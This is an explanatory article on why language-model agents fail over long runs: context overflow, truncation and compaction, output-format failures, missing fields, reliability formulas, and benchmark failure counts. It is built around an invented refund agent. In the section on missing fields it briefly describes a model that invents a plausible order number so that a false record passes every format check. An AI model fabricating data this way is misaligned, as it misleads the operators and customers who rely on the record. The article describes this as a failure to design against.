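# How language-model agents run out of context and break output formats on long or incomplete instructions

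## How an agent uses its context, and three ways a run breaks

A language model reads and writes text in small units called tokens. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one request. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. The text of earlier actions normally stays in each new request, so a long run gradually fills the window. Other software also has to read the agent's output, so a correct answer can still fail if its format is wrong.

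A token may be a single character or a whole word, and long words break up into several tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words.

### An agent that handles refunds

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle a queue of refund requests. The agent follows a written procedure of about 10,000 words, which covers matters such as return periods and exceptions for damaged goods. The procedure also forbids any refund above $200 without a manager's approval. This is a standing rule, meaning that it limits how the agent may act for the rest of the session. The agent must end each case with a record in JSON, a text format of named fields and values that programs can read.

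The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else. It puts the instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the history so far into one request and sends that to the model. The model responds with a tool call, a structured message that names a tool (say, an order lookup) and supplies its arguments (the order number). The harness runs the lookup, adds the call and its result to the history, and sends the updated request to the model. The full record of a run is called its trajectory.

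The final record has to match a schema, a formal description of the fields, types and limits that the shop's accounting program accepts. The schema might require an order number, a numeric amount, and a decision of "approve", "refuse" or "escalate". The program rejects a record that lacks any of these three fields.

An agent sends everything again at each step because the model keeps nothing between requests. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". The company can also store a conversation on its own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the earlier tokens still go into each request and OpenAI bills for them as input.

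### What fills the window, and how fast

Nearly everything an agent reads or writes counts toward its context limit. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for Claude models, lists the system prompt (the developer's text that precedes the conversation), tool definitions, all messages, tool results, images and documents. The model's output also counts, as does any reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI likewise counts input, output and reasoning tokens. Caching, where the provider reuses work on text it has already processed, lowers the price of those tokens but not their number.

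The refund agent's window might fill up as follows. The figures are invented.

| Item | In the refund agent | Tokens |
| --- | --- | ---: |
| System prompt | Role, tone, form of the final record | 1,500 |
| Tool definitions | Purpose and arguments of each tool | 4,500 |
| Instructions | The written procedure | 14,000 |
| Messages | Customers' emails and the agent's replies | 200 per step |
| Tool calls | Lookups and their arguments | 200 per step |
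| Tool results | Order histories, delivery records | 3,000 per step |
| Reasoning | Text the model writes before acting | 900 per step |
| Output reserve | Room for the next answer | 8,000 |

The first three rows make a fixed part of 20,000 tokens, and each step adds 4,300. A simple formula then gives the length of a run:

steps before overflow = (window − fixed part − output reserve) / growth per step

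With a window of 200,000 tokens:

(200,000 − 20,000 − 8,000) / 4,300 = 172,000 / 4,300 = 40

After 40 steps, the input is 192,000 tokens long and only the reserve is left. The agent can still take one action, but the request after that no longer fits, which is called context overflow. At five steps per case, the agent has closed eight cases by then. The harness has sent about 4.15 million input tokens in total, because each request repeats the earlier ones.

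Growth per step matters much more here than the length of the instructions. Halving the procedure frees 7,000 tokens, enough for one extra step, while halving the tool results lowers growth to 2,800 tokens per step and extends the run to 61 steps. Anthropic's recent models also keep old reasoning in the window by default, while many older ones strip it from the history. Stripping it would remove 900 tokens per step, which alone would extend the run to about 50 steps.

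The formula uses average growth per step, so it gives an estimate for planning, and real runs will vary around it. For example, a single lookup that returns 60,000 tokens of old correspondence uses as much context as 14 average steps.

### Window sizes in late 2026

Most leading models now offer context windows of about a million tokens. In the talk *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026), a developer who is editing a handbook on the subject, traces the jump from roughly 128,000 tokens to Google's Gemini 1.5. Meta's Llama 4 Scout offered ten million, but Breunig says it never caught on.

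Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each have a context window of 1 million tokens and can output up to 128,000 tokens per request. Some older Claude models have a 200,000-token window. OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Because the input and output limits add up to the full window, OpenAI in effect fixes the output reserve itself. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra has the same three limits, according to its entry in the software directory TrustList, *GPT-6.2 Astra*. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026) reports a window of one million tokens for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI gives the same figure in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download. Artificial Analysis, an independent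 tester, equates a million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages in its profile of that model, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

With a million tokens and the same reserve, the refund agent could run for 226 steps instead of 40. An operator may still choose a budget far below that limit because of price. OpenAI doubles the input price of an entire GPT-6 Astra request once its input passes 272,000 tokens, and the refund agent would pass that threshold after 58 steps.

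### When the context runs out

A run of the refund agent can break in three ways: the context runs out before the queue is empty, the final record doesn't fit the required form, or a field the accounting program needs is missing. When the context runs out, what the operator sees depends heavily on the provider and settings.

Sometimes there is a clear error. If the input alone exceeds the window, Anthropic's API rejects the request with the message "prompt is too long". If the input fits but the input plus the maximum requested output does not, Claude models before version 4.5 also reject the request. Later versions start writing anyway, and if they reach the limit, they stop and return a code that gives the reason. FriendliAI, a company that hosts models, warns in its support page *What is context length, and what limits apply to it?* that it too may reject a request whose input and requested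 output are together too long. So if the refund agent sends 195,000 tokens to a 200,000-token model and asks for up to 8,000 back, one service may refuse immediately and another may break off partway through the record. Some harnesses have a specific error for this problem, such as Strands Agents' *ContextWindowOverflowError*, which the developer's code can catch.

Sometimes a run loses part of its context without an error. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Conversations API* describes a "truncation" setting that determines whether an overlong conversation produces an error or loses some of its turns. Anthropic notes that chat applications can also manage the window on a first-in, first-out basis. *Context Management*, a guide from the cloud platform CloudBase, recommends automatic truncation where only recent turns matter and earlier issues are resolved. Truncation is riskier for the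 refund agent. Suppose a manager approved a $450 refund early in the session and the service later drops that message. The run continues normally, and the agent refuses the refund or asks for approval a second time. The log contains no overflow error, so anyone who counts overflow errors will miss this case.

Performance can also get worse while everything still fits in the context window and nothing is missing. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for the decline in accuracy and recall as the token count grows. *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*, a 2025 essay by Breunig, gives some early examples. When Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro play a Pokémon video game, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans once the context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, even though its window held more than a million. DeepMind called this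 observation anecdotal. The data company Databricks found that the correctness of Meta's Llama 3.1 405b began to fall at around 32,000 tokens.

These models are old, so their thresholds are weak evidence of where a late-2026 model's performance starts to decline. Factors other than length also matter. In another case that Breunig relays, a small, compressed Llama model failed a query when given 46 tools but succeeded with 19, although both prompts fitted easily into its context window. The budget formula is best treated as an upper limit, since the agent may become unreliable some way below it.

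### Compaction and pruning

Compaction replaces older history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model, so that the run can continue. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer to do this on their servers. With OpenAI's version, the developer sets a token threshold (200,000 in the example in OpenAI's *Compaction*), and the server compacts the conversation when the count crosses it. A developer can also send a full window to a separate service and get a compacted one back. The summary itself takes up room, so if the refund agent compacts 40 steps into 5,000 tokens and keeps its fixed part whole, it gains room for only 38 more steps. A bigger problem is that anything the summary omits, which may include standing rules, is no longer in the model's context. Such losses can be hard to check for with OpenAI's version, because it returns the compacted history as an encrypted item that OpenAI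 describes as opaque and not meant for human reading. In its chat application, Anthropic automatically summarises earlier messages for paying users who have code execution switched on, and keeps the full history for later reference. Anthropic expects most users to meet length errors only rarely as a result.

Tool-output pruning deletes the text of old tool results but keeps the rest of the conversation, including the record of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic offers it as "tool result clearing"; researchers also call it elision or observation masking. In the refund agent, tool results account for 3,000 of the 4,300 tokens that each step adds. If the harness keeps only the five most recent results, each older step shrinks to 1,300 tokens and the 200,000-token window lasts for 120 steps. Pruning doesn't require a model to write a summary, and it leaves the remaining text unchanged. If the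 agent needs an old result again, it can repeat the lookup, but that takes another step and doesn't work if the result has changed or the tool cannot safely run twice. Pruning also does little for an agent whose history consists mostly of messages or reasoning.

### When the record does not fit the required form

Even with plenty of context left, the refund agent may produce a record that the accounting program cannot use. It might add a friendly sentence before the JSON, write "forty dollars" where the schema requires a number, or give the decision as "partly approve", which is not one of the allowed values. These are format failures, in which the receiving program cannot parse the output or the output violates the schema. Developers can prevent many of them with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema as the model writes.

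Output truncation happens when an answer reaches its length cap, which providers usually set separately from the context window. FriendliAI, for example, marks such an answer with the code "length". Even a short record can be cut off if reasoning counts toward the same cap, as it does at Anthropic. If the refund agent can write 8,000 tokens and uses 7,500 for reasoning, a 600-token record ends before its closing bracket. Blocking wrong tokens doesn't prevent this, because every token before the cutoff was correct.

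Many harnesses handle a bad record with validate-and-retry. They check the output against the schema and, if it fails, prompt the model again with the error message attached. This often makes sense, but the failed record and the error message usually stay in the history, so repeated format failures use up context and can lead to other breakdowns.

### When a field is missing

Suppose the accounting program rejects a record because it has no order number. There are two quite different ways this can come about.

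- **The user never supplied it.** The customer wrote "I want my money back for the blue kettle" and gave no order number, and no tool can find one. The instruction is underspecified: it omits information that the agent needs.
- **The model left it out.** The order number is in the customer's email, or in a tool result, and the model did not copy it into the record.

A missing field produces the same error message whether the model left it out or the customer never supplied it, but the two cases call for different responses. If the model left it out, a retry has a fair chance of working, because the value is there to copy. If the customer never supplied it, retrying cannot produce the true value, and the agent has to ask the customer or pass the case to a person. When a strict schema requires an order number and has no way to mark it as unknown, the model may invent a plausible one, and the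 false record then passes every format check. Letting the field be empty avoids this, but the schema will then also accept records from which the model dropped a number it had.

How a model handles incomplete instructions depends partly on its training. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling routine gaps from context and asking focused questions where the answer matters. This is a vendor's description, not a measurement, and asking questions is less useful when an agent works through a queue overnight with nobody there to reply.

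Compaction makes this distinction harder to draw. A customer may give the order number in the first message, only for a summary to omit it 30 steps later. The model's context is then the same as if the customer had never supplied the number, but the cause is a loss of context. The error message alone can't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to compare what the customer originally provided with what was in the window when the model wrote the record.

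### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical models of reliability use the probability that an agent carries out one step correctly to calculate how it fares over many steps. Their accuracy depends on their assumptions, e.g., that errors at different steps are independent. Counts of failed benchmark runs show which breakdowns end runs, but only on tasks researchers chose. Reports from services in use cover real work, but silent losses leave no error to report, and the operator usually cannot say what would have happened under other settings. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause by changing one thing at a time, such as the context length or whether a detail is missing, though the tasks are often rather artificial. Trials of remedies such as compaction and pruning test whether a fix helps with a particular model and harness, and it is unclear how far the results apply to others.

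## Modelling and measuring reliability over many steps

The budget formula shows that the refund agent has room for 40 steps in a 200,000-token window and 226 in a million-token window, but not whether it will get them all right. A one-line model gives a first estimate of how likely that is, and recent experiments show fairly clearly where the estimate is wrong.

### The simplest model

Suppose a run has H steps, the agent carries out each step correctly with probability r, and a single error spoils the run. If the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply. The chance of getting two steps right is r × r, the chance of getting three right is r × r × r, and for the whole run:

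P(success) = r^H

| Steps | r = 0.99 | r = 0.999 |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent run about ten times as long at the same risk. With a per-step reliability of r = 0.99, the refund agent completes 40 steps without an error 67% of the time, but 226 steps only 10% of the time. The larger window mostly lets it run long enough that an error becomes likely. To have a 90% chance of completing 226 steps without an error, it would need a per-step reliability of about 99.95%.

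Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, stated the same idea in terms of time. The hazard is the chance that a run that has succeeded so far fails in the next moment. If the hazard is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success (70% becomes 49%). The agent then has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord found that a constant hazard fits data from METR, an organisation that compares agents' success rates with the time humans need for the same tasks, but he called the evidence only suggestive.

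### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that errors are independent, that r is the same at every step, and that the agent never recovers from an error.

When errors are not independent, average per-step reliability r is a much poorer predictor of whether a run succeeds. With 50 steps and r = 0.99, 61% of runs succeed if errors are independent. The success rate is 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, and 50% if no run contains more than one error.

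In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 19 models on chains of up to 20 subtasks in simulated web services. The models passed 93% of the subtasks when they attempted each one alone. If subtasks failed independently, the models would pass about 23% of the 20-subtask chains (0.93^20). They passed 61%, or 74% excluding chains that no model passed. When the team calculated the prediction from each subtask's own pass rate instead of the average, chains still succeeded 33 percentage points more often than predicted.

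Correlated errors could explain this gap, but so could the way the benchmark works. The grader checks only the final answer, the final state and the earlier subtasks on which later ones depend. Passing runs on the clean 20-subtask chains took a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask. Many of these chains probably had fewer than 20 steps that could make the run fail, so the result is weaker evidence against independent errors than it first appears.

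The same benchmark gives good evidence that r is not constant, because a large part of the risk was in the last step. On the clean chains, 77% of failing runs had brought the service to the correct final state and failed only when delivering the answer. The grader ignores differences in punctuation, but it fails an answer that embeds a number in prose or omits a required identifier.

Overall success rates are a poor guide to how r changes during a run. In 2026 Ord dropped the half-life hypothesis and concluded that agents' hazard falls as a task goes on, because success declines more slowly with length than a constant hazard predicts. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such curves cannot show this, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces them too. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and has r = 0.9 on the other half. It succeeds on 67% of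 tasks at ten steps and 56% at twenty. So 33% of runs fail in the first ten steps, but only 17% of the remaining runs fail in the next ten. The hazard seems to fall because runs on the hard tasks tend to fail early, even though r never changes within any task.

Zhao then tested whether a step gets harder when it is part of a longer task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, computed a chain of numbers in which each value depends on the previous one. The chain had 24 or 48 steps, and the first 24 were identical. In the first experiment, the model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there and in 573 of 800 when it continued. In a second experiment, among runs that had been correct until then, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short task and 13.4% in the long one. Most of the effect came from the longer lists of coefficients in the prompt, which added 144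 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the same 48 steps when they were part of a 96-step task.

So r can depend on the length of the whole task, and a value measured on short tasks may be too optimistic for long ones. Zhao's models were small and the tasks involved no tools, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a frontier agent.

The third assumption, that nothing is ever repaired, makes the model too pessimistic. If the agent notices and fixes a share c of its errors, the effective per-step reliability is

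r' = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − c)

If each step succeeds with probability r = 0.99 and the agent repairs half of its errors, the effective success rate per step, r', is 0.995, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. Repairs also take steps, and therefore use context.

How often agents recover depends on the model and the fault. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds faults such as timeouts, renamed fields and conflicting sources to tool tasks, always leaving at least one way to reach the right answer. The best of twelve models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 45%. Agents mostly failed because they misdiagnosed the fault or chose an ineffective remedy. Targeted hints helped them solve many of the tasks they had failed, while extra computation helped less. All the models predate the current generation, so c may well be higher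 today.

### Mittal's test on nine models

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran the most direct test of the r^H model, with 10,664 trajectories from nine models. A simulator knew the correct result of every task, so no language model had to judge the answers. There were four families of synthetic tasks:

- **Ledger:** keep several account balances up to date through a series of operations, then report one of them.
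- **Refchain:** follow one variable through a series of assignments amid distractions.
- **Cipher:** apply a series of edits to a short string, in order.
- **ToolQA:** reach a target a fixed number of hops away by inspecting one node at a time. Each inspection reveals where the next hop leads, so the agent cannot plan the route in advance.

The first three families also ran under three context regimes, with the same task instances in each. In the natural regime, the model received one instruction per turn and kept the full history. In the compressed regime, it worked through the same number of turns with a shortened history and a carried-over state. In the padded regime, it received all the operations in a single turn.

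Mittal fitted three shapes to the results of each combination of model and task family: the geometric curve r^H, a straight line, and a threshold where success stays high and then drops. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations. This means only that it beat two alternatives, and the results for ToolQA, the one family in which the agent chooses its own tool calls, look rather different:

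| Model | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
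| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Under the geometric model, doubling the number of hops should square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B should have fallen from 87% at 8 hops to about 75% at 16, but it fell to 13%. Llama-3.3-70B should have succeeded about 44% of the time at 16 hops, but it never did. Success for these two models drops more abruptly than the geometric model predicts. Results for the smaller models are erratic, and Qwen2.5-7B even improved between 4 and 16 hops. Every rate in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per cell. With so few runs, a measured 33% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

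Accuracy also fell within long trajectories, from 58% of steps in the first third to 44% in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard, but accuracy would also fall under a constant hazard, because agents in the study rarely recovered from a first error and the share of derailed runs would grow over time. Zhao's comparison avoids this problem by counting only runs that were correct up to the step being measured.

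In 21% of trajectories, the harness could not parse the output of at least one turn as a valid action, and this share rose with the number of steps. A constant risk per turn is enough to produce such a rise. If 1.5% of turns are unparseable, about 21% of 16-turn trajectories will contain at least one. Mittal dropped three other small models because they did not keep to the response format, so the 21% excludes the models most prone to this failure.

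The comparison of context regimes is perhaps the most useful result for operators. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% in the natural regime and about 50% in the compressed one (slopes of -0.44 and -0.69 on a logarithmic scale). In the padded regime, the odds started lower but fell at about the same rate as in the natural one (a slope of -0.40). Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the context.

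The evidence supports only the narrower claim that this way of shortening a history did harm, because the compressed regime removed the model's record of its own earlier work as well as shortening the text. Trimming context has helped in other trials. The evidence also does not show that length is harmless, since 144 extra tokens did a lot of damage in Zhao's experiments.

Most of the nine models date from 2024, and several are small. Per-step reliability rose with size among the open models, but the correlation was weak (0.36). The results therefore don't show how reliable a frontier model of late 2026 is per step, or at what length its success rate would drop. Mittal calls eventual collapse a mathematical certainty because r never reached 1 on any non-trivial task. Under the model's assumptions, any agent with r below 1 eventually collapses, but one with r = 0.9999 would still succeed half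 the time at 6,900 steps. Mittal's longest tasks had 32 steps, and the ToolQA runs stopped short of that because the budget ran out.

### A projection that does not follow from its average

Mittal also uses the results to estimate success on longer tasks. From a mean per-step reliability of 0.61, the study projects a success rate of 0.42 at 8 steps, 0.36 at 15, 0.33 at 20, 0.30 at 30 and 0.24 at 100. These rates are much higher than compounding 0.61 over each step would give, since 0.61^8 is about 0.02 and 0.61^100 is effectively zero. No other single value of r fits the projections either, because a rate of 0.42 at 8 steps requires r = 0.90, while 0.24 at 100 steps requires r = 0.986.

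Averaging could explain the numbers if Mittal first raised each combination's own r to the power H and then took the mean. The mean of the powers is never smaller than the power of the mean, and the gap is enormous when the values differ a lot. The following invented mix of the 36 combinations has a mean r of 0.61:

| Share of combinations | r | Success at 8 steps | Success at 100 steps |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
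| 22% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 0.97 | 78% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.88 | 36% | 0% |
| 48% | 0.225 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 0.61 | 41% | 23% |

This mix gives 36%, 34% and 30% at 15, 20 and 30 steps, so it matches all five projections to within about a percentage point. Mittal does not state how the averaging worked, so this is only a possible explanation.

Differences between whole models probably don't explain a success rate of 0.24 at 100 steps, since about two of the nine models would have to be almost faultless, and every model did badly on ToolQA at 16 hops. Differences between combinations of model and task are a more plausible explanation, since the strongest models declined very little on Refchain and much more on Cipher. Even then, about a fifth of the combinations would need an r very close to 1, and they would have to count as trivial to fit Mittal's statement that r never reached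 1 on non-trivial tasks.

If this explanation is right, the 0.24 describes a mixture of combinations, some of which almost always succeed while the rest almost always fail, and not any particular agent on a hundred-step job. An operator who wants to use r^H should measure r separately for each kind of task instead of raising an overall average to a power.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

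An agent's results can also vary between attempts at the same task. Two measures capture this: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs on a task, its pass@8 is 99.999999%, while its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service where the agent looks up orders, follows a written policy and changes a database. They argued that pass@k suits work such as programming, where tests can pick out a correct attempt, and that customer service needs consistency. If a task has n runs and c of them succeed, the unbiased estimates are:

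pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The first formula gives the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes. The second gives the share with at least one success. Both are averaged over the tasks.

The estimates are very noisy when n is not much larger than k. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, and the formula estimates its pass^8 at 2.2%. An agent with a true success rate of 80% has a pass^8 of 17%. The estimate would have been 0% with seven successes, 20% with nine, and 100% with ten. The formula is right on average over many repetitions, but ten runs of a single task give little information about its pass^8.

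At the time, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs on τ-bench's retail tasks and had a pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, of about 25%. If every attempt had independently had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only about 2%. It was higher because some tasks were easy for the model and some nearly impossible, so the eight attempts at any one task tended to end the same way.

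The same pattern appears in current models. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested models on 507 business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs and solved 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them all 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of single runs but solved only 17.6% of tasks every time. The models differ by about 9 points in single-run success and about 30 points in tasks solved every time, because Kimi-K3's failures are spread over many more tasks.

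The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On the programming tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, against 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, against 36 for GPT-6 Astra. Someone who can check several attempts and keep the best would prefer Claude Opus 5.5. The refund shop would value GPT-6 Astra's consistency more, because it can issue each refund only once.

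Repeating a task unchanged tests only part of reliability. The twelve metrics proposed in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also cover how agents cope with faults and reworded instructions, whether they can tell when they are likely to fail, and how much harm their errors do. The paper's score for consistent outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. A task contributes 0 if p = 50%, 0.64 if p = 90%, and 1 if p = 100%. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

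Across the study's 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose considerably. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research tasks. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study doesn't show whether the latest models have broken this trend.

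### How scoring can hide these failures

Suppose the shop tests its refund agent in 100 sessions. In 60 of them every record is correct, in 15 a record is wrong, in 10 the final output cannot be parsed, and in 15 the context overflows before the agent finishes. The shop could report any of these figures:

| Scoring rule | Reported success |
| --- | ---: |
| Leave out runs without a valid submission | 60 of 75, or 80% |
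| Count every unfinished or unparseable run as wrong | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| Count the best of three attempts | about 94% |

The last figure assumes independent attempts at equally hard sessions.

Leaving out runs distorts results most when the reason for leaving them out is related to what the test measures. Overflow mainly affects long tasks, so a benchmark that drops overflowed runs removes its longest and probably hardest cases, which makes agents look more reliable over many steps than they are. Zhao gives a good example of how to handle this. In the 96-step task, 69 of 800 runs gave no parseable answer. Counting them as failures, as Zhao did, gives the gap of 31.5 percentage points. Dropping such runs in every condition reduces the gap to 27 points, and counting all 69 as correct still leaves a gap of at least 22.8 points.

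Exclusions can also be far larger. Wan and colleagues left one frontier model out of their ranking because a safety filter in its API declined 87.8% of its runs. The model passed 90.9% of the rest, but would have scored about 11% if the team had counted the declined runs as failures. Neither score alone would represent the model fairly, and the team reported both the refusals and the pass rate.

A benchmark can also exclude failures before scoring begins. While building theirs, Li and colleagues removed tasks that agents repeatedly failed to finish. This is a sensible way to remove broken tasks, but it may also remove some that reliably cause agents to loop until they run out of context.

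Counting overflow as a wrong answer avoids inflating the score but hides the cause of the failure. Twenty-five of the refund agent's 40 failures were not caused by its judgement about refunds. If the shop sees only "60% correct", it may rewrite the refund procedure when it should be shortening tool results or fixing the output format. Wan and colleagues found that most failing runs had done the work correctly, which they could tell only because their grader scores the final state and the delivered answer separately.

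Reporting the best of several attempts makes an unreliable agent look reliable. In Wan and colleagues' study, the 19 models were within seven points of each other when one success in five attempts was enough, but 44 points apart when all five had to succeed. Single runs can also mislead. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 every time, so a single run could have recorded any of the other 12 as a success or a failure. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only the single-attempt success rate, often based on one run, and few say how many runs they used. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a task with no recorded success may still have a success probability above zero. An agent that solves a task 10% of the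 time will fail all five attempts 59% of the time.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict the r^H model. A system called MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly using GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model.

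MAKER sends the model a separate request for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER discards any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and requests another. It keeps sampling until one answer has three more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next request.

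If the model gives the correct answer with probability p and all its wrong answers are the same (the worst case for a vote), then requiring a lead of k votes gives:

P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If each move is correct with probability p = 0.999, the chance of making about a million correct moves without voting is about 1 in 10^456. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate per move to about one in a billion, and the whole run then succeeds 99.9% of the time. At p = 0.99, the run succeeds 34% of the time with a lead of three and 99% with a lead of four. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

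The r^H model still applies to MAKER. Voting brings r so close to 1 that r^H stays high even over a million steps, and it removes most errors before they can affect the next move. Short, separate requests also keep the context from growing. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. Similarly, in a much smaller test by Zhao, Qwen3-8B's error rate returned to that of a short task when the model received the second half of a 48-step chain as a new task with the correct starting value. In practice, it is hard to get a starting value one can trust, and MAKER uses the vote to provide it.

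Discarding malformed answers differs from the scoring trick of dropping invalid runs because MAKER has to replace every discarded answer, at extra cost, and still get every move right. Excessive length and faulty formatting also turned out to be signs of error. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, against around 0.1% for shorter ones. A more lenient parser that repaired faulty formats let through more cases in which the first two votes on a move were both wrong. Such shared errors are the main danger to voting, because extra votes don't help if the model keeps making the same mistake. One move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

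This approach needs a task that someone can divide into small steps in advance, and a short, complete description of the task's current state. The correct answer to each step has to be more likely than any wrong one, and the system must be able to tell when two answers agree. The Towers of Hanoi meets these conditions unusually well, especially because the researchers supplied the strategy. They got promising early results when agents had to work out for themselves how to divide up the multiplication of large numbers, but they describe wider use as future work.

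Parts of the refund agent's work would qualify. The shop could give each case a fresh context and take a vote on "approve", "refuse" or "escalate" before issuing any refund. Replies to customers would be harder to compare, since two good emails rarely match word for word.

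## Counts of failed runs in agent benchmarks

Several benchmark teams have counted how runs end as well as how many succeed. In most of these counts, context overflow is rare, while step limits, faulty tool calls and wrong answers are much more common. But the teams set different limits and used different definitions, so each count mainly describes one combination of models and harness.

### AgentBench in 2023

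Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, tested 27 models in eight environments, including a database, an online shop and a card game. They sorted every run into one of five outcomes:

- **Complete:** the run ended normally, whether or not the answer was right.
- **Context limit exceeded:** the run ended in context overflow.
- **Invalid format:** the model did not follow the required output format.
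- **Invalid action:** the format was right, but the action or its arguments were not allowed.
- **Task limit exceeded:** the model used up its turns or began to repeat itself.

Invalid format accounted for 10.4% of outcomes for open models and 6.0% for commercial ones. Most of this gap arose because open models left far more of their runs incomplete. Among incomplete runs, the share with invalid format was almost the same, at 17% for open models and 16% for commercial ones.

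The rate of format failures also varied widely by task. They made up 53.3% of outcomes in the database environment, 38.5% in the card game, 17.2% in the online shop and none in the other five. The database format check was strict and did not allow retries. Even GPT-4 sometimes failed it. In one run, GPT-4 explained how to write an update command and gave a generic template, without the required "Action" label or a usable command.

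The headline shares may be somewhat too low. Invalid-format failures average 13.6% across the eight environments but 9.1% across the 27 models, weighting each environment or model equally. The two averages are close for context overflow and task limits, so the paper may have counted some runs as complete in one table and as format failures in the other.

Overflow occurred only in text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two old OpenAI models with windows of 2,048 tokens. It accounted for 3.0% of commercial outcomes, or about 12% for those two models if each of the eight commercial models had equal weight. The other models never overflowed because the harness dropped the oldest messages whenever the input passed about 3,500 tokens and gave the model a count of the missing messages. If a model then failed because it lacked something from those messages, the run would appear under another label,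 such as task limit exceeded.

### Separate labels in 2025

Two benchmarks from 2025 list context overflow and format errors as separate failures, but their failure analyses don't give the share of each. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on long series of related database, operating-system and knowledge-graph tasks. Its status codes distinguish a wrong answer in the right format, a run that never submits an answer, a format violation and a context overflow.

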